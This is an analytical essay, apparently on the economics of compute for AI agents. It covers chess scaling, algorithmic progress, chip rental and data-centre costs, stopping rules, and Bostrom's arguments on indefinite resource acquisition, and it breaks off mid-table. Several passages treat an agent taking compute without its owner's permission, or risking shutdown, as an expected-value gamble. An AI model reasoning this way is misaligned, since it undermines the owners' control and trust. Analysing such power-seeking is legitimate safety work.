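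The gains in chess over longer periods are very large. The earlier claim that a modern program could have matched Kasparov on a 1994 home computer agrees with a forum contributor's 2020 estimate for Stockfish 8, a program from 2016. For a second version of the estimate a year later, the contributor used a series of matches between copies of the program. In each match one copy had half as much time as the other, and the next match halved both times. The contributor added up the rating losses and used published speeds to match each time limit to a year's hardware. A good home processor examined about 71 million positions a second in 2021, and a 1995 Pentium about 6,200. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, examined around 200 million a second on special chips.

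Matches between copies of a program tend to exaggerate rating differences, so a ladder of ratings built from them may understate how well Stockfish 8 would play on old machines. But the rating at the top of the ladder comes from games between programs, so any comparison with a human champion is rough. Nobody could have written Stockfish 8 in 1994, because its developers found their improvements by playing huge numbers of test games on much faster computers.

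### Training instead of searching

A program can also do more of its computation in advance. In 2021 Andy Jones trained neural networks to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides, and combined them with search. With ten times as much training, a program needed only about one-fifteenth as much search during play to play equally well, until there was almost no search left to remove.

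The best mixture depends on how often the agent will use what it learns. Suppose it wants a fixed standard of play over N moves. It spends T on training and s on searching for each move, so the total is T + N × s. At Jones's exchange rate, s falls in proportion to T^(−1.18), and a little calculus shows that the total is lowest when:

*T = 1.18 × N × s*

The agent should use slightly more compute for training than for all the search it will ever do. A program that will play millions of games should therefore train for a long time and move quickly, while one that will play a single important game should rely much more on search.

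The trade-off is less uniform for language models. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that a small model with extra inference-time compute could beat one about 14 times larger on mathematics questions that the small model already solved some of the time. On the hardest questions, using the compute for training helped more.

### How much have language models gained?

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the gains from better methods by training small models with the public model designs and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and better designs gave 3.7. If the two multiply, the total is about 44, or nearly a doubling every year. But the largest training runs used 10^19 operations, which is tiny by current standards, and Patel and Han think careful selection of text may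 matter less for large models.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

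Kaplan's data include three older Claude models with almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before later training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, the models scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned rewards. That practice also takes compute, so the higher scores were not entirely due to better methods.

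In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models has also fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from compute, would suggest a slowdown. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that, under one such law, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, so a method that halved it without extra compute would have a compute-equivalent gain of 90.

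Estimates of the overall pace of algorithmic progress are uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the assumptions behind these estimates could change them by close to a factor of ten. Part of the difficulty is that some methods help only when there is a lot of compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, using mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each token. It might have the same effect as 1.1 times the compute in a training run of 10^20 operations and 4 times the compute in one of 10^25, so a developer with little hardware would gain little from it.

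### When does a better method reduce the demand for compute?

A better method of thinking can let an agent reach the same decision with fewer processors. It can also make each processor more productive, which strengthens the incentive to buy more.

To see which effect wins, suppose that a new method makes every processor count double. An agent with ten processors is now where it would have been with twenty. Adding one more processor still increases its effective compute by 10%, so the extra processor is worth more than before only if a 10% increase is worth more at the higher level. This gives a simple condition:

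- If each doubling of effective compute is worth more than the last, a better method increases the demand for compute.
- If each doubling is worth the same, demand stays as it was.
- If each doubling is worth less than the last, demand falls.

In all three cases, each extra processor can add less than the one before. If returns are exactly logarithmic, the new method improves the agent's results, but the agent buys the same amount of hardware as before.

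The earlier example of a $100 decision, where thinking costs $2 a second, moves from one of these cases to another. Only the method's speed changes in the table.

| Speed of the method | Best thinking time | Quality, as a share of the maximum | Expected gain after paying for the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 8.9 seconds | 20% | $2 |
| ½ | 18.3 seconds | 60% | $23 |
| 1 | 16.1 seconds | 80% | $48 |
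| 2 | 11.5 seconds | 90% | $67 |
| 4 | 7.5 seconds | 95% | $80 |

Speeding up a very slow method makes the agent think longer, because thinking has become worthwhile. Once the quality passes about 63%, too little is left to gain from thinking longer, so further speedups shorten the thinking time.

At the best stopping point, another second of thinking is worth exactly the $2 it costs, so buying more compute at that price gains the agent nothing. Doubling the speed of its method, from 1 to 2, gains the agent $19 per decision. An agent that has already bought all the compute worth buying should therefore work on improving its method next, unless finding a better one would cost more than it would save.

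Any measure with a ceiling ends up in the last of the three cases. Fogelson and colleagues prove a related result for measures without a ceiling. It concerns two developers with the same methods and hardware prices, one of which keeps increasing its spending exponentially. If the measure grows reasonably smoothly, the gap between their scores closes only when the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

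The economist William Stanley Jevons described the opposite case in 1865. More efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal because engines had become worth using for more jobs. AI developers seem to be in a similar position. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its methods improved quickly over the same period. Much of this compute presumably serves a growing number of customers, so the figures are consistent with Jevons's pattern but don't prove it. Patel and Han suggest one mechanism, arguing that the main achievement of model research was to make larger amounts of compute usable at all, for example by preventing big training runs from becoming unstable.

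### Finding better methods takes compute

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so a laboratory needs both researchers and hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which:

*rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45*

If AI makes researchers ten times as productive and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5. An extra unit of compute also becomes 3.5 times as useful, because there are more good ideas to test. If the price of compute and the value of progress don't change, the laboratory should buy compute until it has ten times as much as before.

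In Tadepalli's formula, a laboratory that gets better at choosing experiments should buy more compute. Suppose an AI system designs experiments so well that one unit of research compute does the work of two. Another unit then becomes about 37% more valuable. The laboratory would run fewer experiments and save compute only if it had a fixed goal, such as a particular result by a particular date.

### Do reinvested gains compound?

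An agent that finds a better method of thinking can use it to look for the next one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) asks how large the return on this reinvestment is, and bases part of its argument on human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew severalfold over a few million years, and natural selection kept favouring the increase, so Yudkowsky infers that the returns to better cognition were not falling steeply. The inference is indirect, since natural selection favours traits that help with survival and reproduction, and a larger brain can do that without being any better at designing brains.

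In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the gains are likely to fade, partly because good ideas get harder to find. By one well-known estimate, doubling the density of computer chips now takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Any slow step in the process can also hold up the rest. Exponential growth in hardware has often brought only steady gains in performance, as in the comparison of chess, Go, weather forecasting, proteins and oil.

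Davidson describes a common way to make the disagreement precise. Let r be the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the inputs to research. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, so that software twice as efficient supplies twice the research effort. In the simplest model, each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months:

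| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |

Thorstad in effect argues that r is below 1 or soon will be, while Yudkowsky in effect argues that it could stay above 1 for long enough to matter. Past data may overstate r because developers were also adding hardware, and many methods work better with more hardware. In another of Davidson's invented examples, new methods look about three times as efficient in a large training run but only 2.5 times as efficient in a run the size of the previous year's. Davidson expects the bias to be small, since companies probably measure their progress every few months.

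The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

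Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra labour it takes to double overall progress. Software is only one source of progress, so software research would have to go two to three times as fast. Labour is only one input to that research, so it would have to rise four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase needed today may be about tenfold. Needing ten times the labour for twice the progress is the kind of diminishing return that Thorstad describes. Yet AI apparently supplied most of that labour within about a year, which hiring could not have done. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

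However, we cannot infer r from a single doubling of the pace. Cotra points out that the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new rate. Tadepalli adds that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research compute as its researchers sped up, and estimates that, after accounting for this, AI caused less than half of the acceleration. AI may deserve some credit for the extra hardware if it made the hardware worth buying, but that would not help predict what happens when the hardware stops growing.

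Fixed hardware could make it much harder for progress to speed up by itself. If better software multiplies only the labour in Tadepalli's formula, while the compute for experiments stays constant, r must exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for this to happen. If the laboratory expands its compute in step with its labour, r has to exceed only 1. Choosing better experiments would put the threshold between these two values. An agent trying to improve itself could therefore have a stronger reason to acquire compute than one that only wants to make better decisions with its current method.

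## What does acquiring compute cost in money, time and risk?

In practice, compute is rarely as easy to acquire as it was for the chess program playing for a $1,000 prize, which could rent each extra computer for the same $50 and use it at once. A few chips are cheap and may be available within minutes, but an agent that wants to double a very large stock of compute may have to wait years and find a new supply of electricity.

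### Renting a chip

AI developers mostly run their models on accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations at the same time. In early December 2026, renting a B200, a recent Nvidia accelerator, cost $8.92 an hour on one price index and $6.62 on another. These prices had risen by 40% and 20% respectively in three months, according to *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026). Older chips had become more expensive too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, by which time providers had sold out of on-demand chips.

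More recent reports suggest that rental prices are falling. At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. A few days later, brokers said in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* that some startups seemed to have committed to more servers than they could use. The index firms quoted by Сизов had seen only a small, one-off dip. Both accounts could be right, since a price can fall for two weeks and still be well above its level three months earlier. Either way, an agent planning to rent should expect the price to move by tens of percent within a few months.

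An agent can avoid hardware prices by paying for the output of somebody else's model. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic made token prices plunge in 2026, while rental prices for chips rose. An agent that only wants longer answers from an existing model can therefore deliberate more for the same money without acquiring hardware, but an agent that wants to train its own model can't avoid hardware prices this way.

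### From one chip to a power station

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a large AI data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing equipment. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) gives estimates of $35 billion from the analysts Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia, which sells the chips. The estimates differ partly because of what the gigawatt has to power. If it covers cooling and other overheads as well as servers, Epoch AI's estimate drops to about $30 billion.

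Bernstein estimates that a rack of 72 accelerators costs $5.9 million. At that price, $35 billion buys about 5,900 racks, or 430,000 accelerators, and each accelerator accounts for about 2.3 kilowatts. The table uses these figures and the higher rental price.

| Accelerators the agent already has | Extra power for the next doubling | Price of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 kilowatts, about as much as a kettle | $9 an hour in rent |
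| 1,000 | 2.3 megawatts | $9,000 an hour in rent |
| 430,000 | 1 gigawatt | $35 billion to build |

Under logarithmic returns, all three doublings improve the agent's performance by the same amount. The first doubling costs less than many people earn in an hour. An existing data centre usually has enough power for one more accelerator, but hardly any have another gigawatt available, which is about the output of a large nuclear plant (Quartz, 2026).

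Chip supply also becomes a limit as an agent's share grows. An agent with 1% of the world's accelerators can double its stock by outbidding other buyers for another 1%, but an agent with 60% cannot double until factories make more. Epoch AI expects the leading AI companies to approach such a large share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total production. Speeding up that production would be difficult because the industry's capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* finds that the biggest data-centre companies are on course to spend more than they take in by the end of 2026, but concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on compute growth.

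Compute can be cheaper for large owners than for renters. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $8.5 billion a year, including electricity, staff and the gradual replacement of equipment. Spread over 430,000 accelerators, that is roughly $2.30 an hour for each, about a third of the lower rental price. This understates what owners pay per hour of use, because they also pay for idle hours. The estimate also depends on how long the chips last. The yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if they need replacing after three years, and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

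### Waiting for the hardware to arrive

More compute can shorten the time an agent spends thinking before it acts, but acquiring that compute also takes time. Among the sites that Epoch AI tracked, companies took or expected to take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives 2.1 years as typical.

Suppose a calculation would take 60 months on an agent's present hardware, and the agent orders enough new hardware to double its speed. The new hardware takes 25 months to arrive, and the agent keeps calculating in the meantime. The remaining 35 months of work then take 17.5 months, so the agent finishes after 42.5 months instead of 60. In general, if a job would take N months on the present hardware and delivery takes D months, with N greater than D, the agent saves (N − D)/2 months. With a 25-month delivery time, a job that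 takes less than 25 months gains nothing because it finishes before the hardware arrives.

The delay matters even more for decisions with a deadline. A data centre that opens in 2029 cannot improve a choice the agent has to make in 2027.

### When it pays to buy later

An agent may also gain by postponing the purchase, because the same money will buy a faster machine. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out when this makes a job finish sooner. They assumed that the speed available at a given price doubles every 18 months, and that the buyer has a fixed budget to spend once. If the job would take N months on a machine bought today, and the buyer waits s months, the total time is:

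*T = s + N × 2^(−s/18)*

Each month of waiting uses up a month but shortens the calculation by about (ln 2)/18, or 3.9%. Waiting is worthwhile as long as 3.9% of the calculation is more than one month, which means that the calculation must be longer than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. A buyer with a longer job should wait until the machines on sale could do it in 26 months. The best wait is therefore:

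*s = 26 × ln(N/26)*

For a job that would take 41.2 months if started at once, the best wait before buying compute is 12 months. The job then takes 26 months to run, so the buyer finishes about three months earlier than by starting at once.

Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, the threshold is 12/ln 1.49, or about 30 months. The growth rate is uncertain, and its range of 36% to 66% a year gives a threshold between 24 and 39 months.

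| Length of the job on today's hardware | Best wait, with speed doubling every 18 months | Total time | Best wait, with speed rising 49% a year | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | None | 24 months | None | 24 months |
| 36 months | 8 months | 34 months | 5 months | 35 months |
| 60 months | 22 months | 48 months | 21 months | 51 months |
| 120 months | 40 months | 66 months | 42 months | 72 months |

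An agent with a ten-year calculation therefore has good reason to want more compute, but equally good reason to wait another three and a half years before buying it.

Better methods of thinking lower the threshold. If an agent could count on the near-doubling every year that Patel and Han measured in small models, and got it for free, the threshold would fall to about 12 months.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption of smooth growth. *Simulations* (2012), which presents the same waiting rule to physicists, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will fail at some point. Even when the long-run trend holds, progress comes in bursts. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. Waiting is justified only for jobs longer than 17 years if growth is 6% a year,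 but for any job longer than 17 months if performance per dollar doubles every year. A buyer in early 2024 could not have known which rate would apply to the following year.

The rule also works differently for an agent that rents. It can start immediately and move to better chips as they appear, so waiting doesn't help it finish sooner. Waiting could save it money if rents fell, but anyone who put off renting an H100 from October 2025 to March 2026 paid 38% more.

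### What can go wrong

An agent that plans on acquiring compute may fail to get it because the supplier changes its terms. In November 2026, Nvidia cracked down on the rental of its chips to Chinese customers through data centres abroad. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia's partners now face a quota of 51% non-Chinese business and that the black-market price of one kind of rack has climbed to $2.8 million.

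The agent may also get the compute and then not need it, like the startups with surplus servers. If a chess program buys the $2,000 computer that adds $100 to its winnings in each game, and its opponents stop playing after eight games, the program loses $1,200, minus the computer's resale value. Renting by the hour avoids this risk but costs more per hour.

Other people may also react to the purchase. Small purchases attract little notice, but Epoch AI estimates the capacity of big data centres from satellite pictures of their cooling equipment, which is very hard to hide. Rivals, regulators and local residents can look at the same pictures and respond. Phillips notes that resistance to AI construction was an issue in the US elections of November 2026.

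An agent that works for someone else also depends on that person's trust. The owner of a chess program gives it a computer, enters it in tournaments and may let it spend some of the winnings. If it took a second computer without permission, the owner might take all of this away. Suppose the program expects to play another 500 games and win $500 in each. Using the second computer for a ten-game match would add $1,000, but being barred from the remaining games would cost it $250,000, so even a 1% chance of that would outweigh the gain.

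Compute taken without permission is also less useful to an agent than compute it is entitled to use, because the rightful owner can take it back at any time and the agent cannot openly use it for work that would reveal where it came from. Asking for a second computer is usually much safer, because a refusal leaves the agent with the compute it already had. But a request can damage trust if the agent asks for far more than its task seems to need.

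### Putting many processors to work

When an agent uses many processors on one problem, some of their capacity is wasted because they interfere with each other. Stockfish gained 179 Elo from eight threads and 218 from eight times the thinking time. If each doubling of time adds about the same Elo, the eight threads did the work of about five and a half, so nearly a third of the hardware's capacity was wasted.

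The waste can be larger with more threads. To play equally well in very short games, a copy running on 64 threads had to examine about twice as many positions as a copy running on one. The loss shrinks as searches get longer. The project estimated by extrapolation that, in the slow games of computer-chess tournaments, more than 300 threads could run with a loss of 20% or less, although nobody had measured this directly.

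In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit that applies to any kind of parallel work. As *How Amdahl's low restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (2017) recounts, some of the overhead has to happen in sequence, and this puts a ceiling on the whole machine's output. If a fraction q of a job has to run in sequence, n processors speed it up by a factor of:

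*1 / (q + (1 − q)/n)*

When q, the share of a job that must run sequentially, is 5%, eight processors make the job 5.9 times as fast, 64 make it 15 times as fast and 1,000 make it just under 20 times as fast. The speedup stays below 20 times however many processors are added. A bigger job often has a smaller sequential share, which is one reason large machines do best on large problems.

An agent can avoid most of this loss by giving each processor a separate problem, or a separate attempt at the same one, but then it has to check the results. If checking an answer takes a tenth as long as producing it, one process can check the work of ten others, and the overhead stays at 10% however many processes the agent runs. If the results have to fit together, like the parts of a large program, the checking can grow much faster than the number of parts, because ten parts form 45 pairs that might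 conflict and a hundred form 4,950.

### How the costs change with size

The table shows how each cost per unit of compute tends to change as an agent's stock of compute grows.

| Cost | Change per unit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developing better software | Falls | One improvement serves every processor |
| An hour of an accelerator's time | Falls at first | A large owner that keeps its chips busy pays less than a renter |
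| Checking separate answers | Stays flat | Each answer takes the same amount of checking |
| Chips | Stays flat, then rises | A buyer with much of the world's supply has to wait for more production |
| Electricity | Stays flat, then rises | Existing sites can power a few more chips but not another gigawatt |
| Delay before the compute is ready | Rises | Renting a chip can take minutes, and building a gigawatt takes about two years |
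| Dividing up a single job | Rises | Processors duplicate work and wait for the sequential part |
| Making results fit together | Rises | The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of parts |
| Reactions from rivals and regulators | Rises | Large sites are visible and affect more people |
| Risk to trust and permissions | Usually rises | An agent with more to its name has more to lose |

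## When should an agent stop seeking more compute?

An agent should stop when the next unit of compute would cost more than the value it adds. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how that point depends on the stakes, the price of compute and how returns change as compute increases. The model starts by assuming a constant price and no risk.

### Returns that never level off

Let S be the stakes of a decision and C the amount of compute the agent buys for it. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling of C adds the same share of the stakes, k. One more unit adds kS/(C × ln 2), where ln 2 is about 0.69. If each unit costs p, the agent should keep buying until the value of another unit falls to p, which happens at:

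*Best amount of compute = kS / (p × ln 2)*

Multiplying by p gives the amount to spend, which is kS/ln 2, or about 1.44kS. This amount doesn't depend on the price. With stakes of $1 million and a k of 1%, the agent should spend about $14,400, whether a unit costs a cent or $100. At $10 a unit, that buys about 1,440 units, and if the price halves, it buys twice as many.

We can check the answer by trying other amounts. Doubling the purchase would cost another $14,400 but add only $10,000 in value. Halving it would save $7,200 but lose $10,000 in value.

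Measured gains give a rough estimate of k. In the AI Security Institute's tests, each doubling of the token limit added 3.5 percentage points on the FrontierMath problems and 0.03 percentage points on HealthBench. If those rates held throughout, an agent that earned $1,000 for a perfect result should spend about $50 on a FrontierMath problem and 43 cents on a HealthBench conversation.

Even simple learning programs can adjust how much compute they use when using it reduces their reward. Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, give the example of a program that turns a solar panel towards the sun. The computer running it uses electricity that could have gone to the grid, so the program's reward should be the energy collected minus the energy used for computing. They tested the idea on 46 Atari games. An ordinary program chose a new action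 12 times a second, while theirs could repeat an action for longer but received a penalty for every decision. It averaged 3.6 decisions a second and scored higher on 75% of the games, after training on the same number of decisions. It used less compute when the researchers raised the penalty and more when they lowered it. These programs controlled only how much of their available compute they used, and none could acquire more.

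### Returns with a ceiling

Logarithmic returns can't continue forever when the best possible result is worth S. A curve that levels off is:

*Value obtained = S × [1 − (C/C₀)^(−a)]*

C₀ is the amount at which compute starts to help, and a larger a means that the curve approaches its ceiling faster. The best amount is now:

*Best amount of compute = C₀ × [aS / (p × C₀)]^(1/(1 + a))*

The table uses an a of 0.5 and a C₀ of 100 units.

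| Stakes | Price of a unit | Best amount | Spending | Share of the stakes obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10 | 6,300 units | $63,000 | 87% |
| $1 million | $5 | 10,000 units | $50,000 | 90% |
| $8 million | $10 | 25,200 units | $252,000 | 94% |

If the price of compute halves, the agent buys 59% more of it but spends 21% less. Raising the stakes eightfold justifies only four times as much compute, compared with eight times as much under logarithmic returns. With the exponential profile from the earlier $100 decision, which levels off even faster, eightfold stakes would increase the best thinking time by a factor of 2.3, from 16 seconds to 37.

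The three curves can look similar over the range that anyone has measured. An agent with very high stakes has to choose among amounts of compute far outside that range, where the curves imply very different decisions about how much to buy.

### Fixed costs and repeated use

Getting more compute often has a fixed cost, such as rewriting software for a new kind of chip. This cost doesn't change the best amount to buy, but it can make buying anything a mistake. If returns are logarithmic, with each doubling worth $10,000, and compute costs $10 a unit, an agent that owns a quarter of its best amount would gain $20,000 from two more doublings and pay $10,800 for them, for a profit of $9,200. An agent that owns half would make only $2,800 from its one remaining doubling. With a fixed cost of $5,000, the first agent should expand to the best amount and the second should stay where it is.

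Large, indivisible purchases cause a related problem. An agent with $100 to spend can buy one machine for $60 that adds $90 in benefit, or two machines for $50 each that add $70 each. The first option offers more benefit per dollar, but the second adds more in total, $140. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) similarly warns about ranking single computations by their value per unit of cost.

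When hardware will serve many decisions, an agent should base its spending on their combined stakes. If it will make ten decisions like the $1 million one, it should spend about $144,000 on the machine, provided the decisions come one at a time so that each can use the whole machine. *MemoWM* (2026) applies the break-even reasoning from the $2,000 chess computer example to how large a model of the world an agent should keep. If the larger of two models saves nothing per use, no amount of reuse will justify it.

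If the agent discounts the future, it values a benefit less the longer it has to wait, so later decisions count for less. In the table, each decision has stakes of $1 million and k is still 1%.

| Decisions the machine will serve | Yearly discount rate | Best spending |
|---|---|---|
| One, immediately | – | $14,400 |
| Five, at the end of each of the next five years | 0% | $72,100 |
| The same five | 5% | $62,500 |
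| The same five | 50% | $25,100 |

Omohundro argues that agents will want resources sooner rather than later because they can then use them for longer. In this example, a machine that arrived after the third of the five decisions would help with only the last two. The agent has to weigh that loss against the savings from waiting for better hardware.

### When the agent doesn't know the curve

An agent rarely knows k in advance. It may think each doubling is equally likely to add nothing or 2% of the stakes. If it has to place a single order, it should act on the average, 1%, and buy up to the same best amount as before. But if it starts with a quarter of that amount, learning k first would be worth about $8,200, because it would then buy nothing if k is zero and buy up to twice the earlier best amount if k is 2%. A trial that settled the question would be worth running if it cost less than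 this.

In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a step-by-step approach on AI agents doing long research and engineering tasks. Between an early checkpoint and the end of the runs, the average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9 out of 100, but the share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83% to 48%. Further compute was therefore adding nothing in many runs, even though the average had risen.

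One policy estimates how much a run will improve over the next interval and over its whole remaining budget, using other models' results and the run's own progress so far. It continues for one more interval if either gain justifies the extra compute, then repeats the estimates. A one-step rule, which considers only the next interval, can stop just before a delayed gain, and considering the whole budget guards against this. On recorded runs, the policy saved about a third of the time and lowered scores by 2.4% on one set of tasks and 3.3% on the other.

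Whether cutting compute by a third is worth a 2.4% lower score depends on the stakes. On a $300 run, the cut saves $100. If a result's value is proportional to its score, the cut is worthwhile only when the full result is worth less than about $4,200. The researchers also calibrated the price of compute in these tests on other models' runs, so we can't infer from the one-third saving how much compute an agent should buy at market prices.

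### The risk of losing everything

So far the agent could lose only what it paid. An attempt to acquire compute can also cost an agent what it already has, for example if its owner finds out and shuts it down. The agent should go ahead only if:

*chance of failure < gain / (gain + loss if it fails)*

Suppose an agent expects to obtain 0.90S and would lose all of it if an attempt to acquire more compute failed. If the extra compute would add 0.01S, the agent should not make the attempt when the chance of failure is above 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%. At a 1% chance of failure, the attempt has an expected gain of only 0.0009S. With stakes of $1 million, that is $900, so the attempt would be a mistake if the compute cost more than $900.

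In the next table, success always halves the gap between the result the agent expects and the best possible result, and failure always leaves the agent with nothing.

| Share of the stakes expected now | Share expected after success | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 82% |
| 50% | 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 95% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5% |

An agent that is doing badly can have good reason to take a large risk for more compute, while one that is doing well has reason to be very careful.

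The original stopping rule can also account for risk. Suppose each doubling carries a 0.5% chance of losing about 0.90S. The expected loss is then 0.45% of S per doubling, which reduces the gain from 1% of S to 0.55% and lowers the best amount to spend from $14,400 to about $7,900.

Some agents would be more cautious than this. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems so that money and compute have diminishing value for them. Such a system would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. In its main example, the value of wealth w, in dollars, is:

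*u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)*

The system's utility can never exceed 1, however much it owns. It would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the whole universe. If it already had $394 and would lose it by failing, it should refuse to gamble for the universe when the chance of failure is above 1.9%. With $1,000, the limit is about one in 22,000. By contrast, a system that valued resources in direct proportion to their amount would choose an even chance at the universe over a certain payment of anything less than half of it.

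Forethought's proposal restrains the agent only when failure is a real possibility. The system still prefers more to less, so it would take compute that was free and safe. An extremely powerful system might be nearly certain of success, in which case the proposal wouldn't restrain it.

### Could acquisition go on indefinitely?

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could keep acquiring resources even if each addition helped it very little. It could build a spacecraft that travels to another star system, copies itself using local material and sends the copies further out. One successful craft could be enough to gradually reach much of the observable universe. Even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could use the extra resources to calculate better plans and build stronger defences for it. Bostrom writes that this might continue "indefinitely even if it were subject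 to steeply declining returns," because acquiring more resources would keep getting easier.

This argument depends mostly on the cost of compute falling fast enough. Under logarithmic returns, the value of another unit is inversely proportional to the amount the agent has, so the cost per unit must fall at least that fast, which means each doubling must cost no more than the one before. With the ceiling curve and an a of 0.5, each doubling must cost at least 29% less than the one before.

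Bostrom accepts that agents without cheap ways of acquiring and using resources may often find that getting more isn't worth the cost. For today's agents, each doubling of a stock of accelerators costs more than the one before. Self-copying spacecraft could avoid this problem, because the copies use material that the agent didn't have before.

An agent should also seek more compute only if it has no better use for the resources required. For example, computers and defences compete for the same material. If each doubling of computers adds 1% to the value of the agent's plans and each doubling of defences adds 3%, then under Omohundro's resource balance principle the agent should put a quarter of the material into computers. It could then expand forever while still putting most of its material into defences.

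The hardest condition to meet is negligible risk from expanding. If an agent expects 0.90S, and another expansion would add only a millionth of S but could lose it everything, the agent should refuse when the chance of disaster is more than about 1.1 in a million. The acceptable risk shrinks along with the returns, so a risk that was acceptable at the start may not be later. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes the broader point that classic arguments about AI takeover rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, the AI's choice becomes much more complicated.

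### Would discounting stop the expansion?

An agent that discounts the future might eventually stop seeking more compute. The weight it gives to future rewards shrinks exponentially with time, while the speed of light limits how fast its resources can grow. Resources gained far enough in the future would therefore be worth almost nothing to it now.

Bostrom argues that if an agent discounts the future so heavily that resources obtained later are worth almost nothing to it now, the cost of obtaining them would also count for almost nothing now. At a discount rate of 5% a year, postponing a launch by a century divides both the benefit and the cost by about 131, so the delay doesn't change whether the launch is worthwhile.

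The reply is correct, with one small qualification, which Bostrom mentions as a constant factor. The agent spends resources on a launch before it receives any in return. If they arrive 20 years later, discounting at 5% a year divides their value by a further 2.65. A spacecraft that brings in three times the resources it uses is then worth launching at any date, and one that brings in only twice what it uses never is. A high discount rate can therefore prevent the expansion from starting, and Bostrom lists it among the reasons a superintelligence might not develop a technology.

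Discounting alone would not stop the expansion partway, but diminishing returns could. If the resources gained from each launch become less useful, until they are worth only twice as much as the resources it uses instead of three times, the agent should stop.

### An agent that wants 32 paperclips

Bostrom also considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the agent would keep checking as long as doing so had no relevant downside and nothing else served its goal better.

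A made-up example shows how much depends on the cost of checking. An agent starts with a 1% chance of having made a mistake, each check cuts the remaining chance by 90%, and success is worth $1 million.

| Check | Expected benefit | Cost if it stays at $5 | Cost if it halves each time | Cost if it falls tenfold each time |
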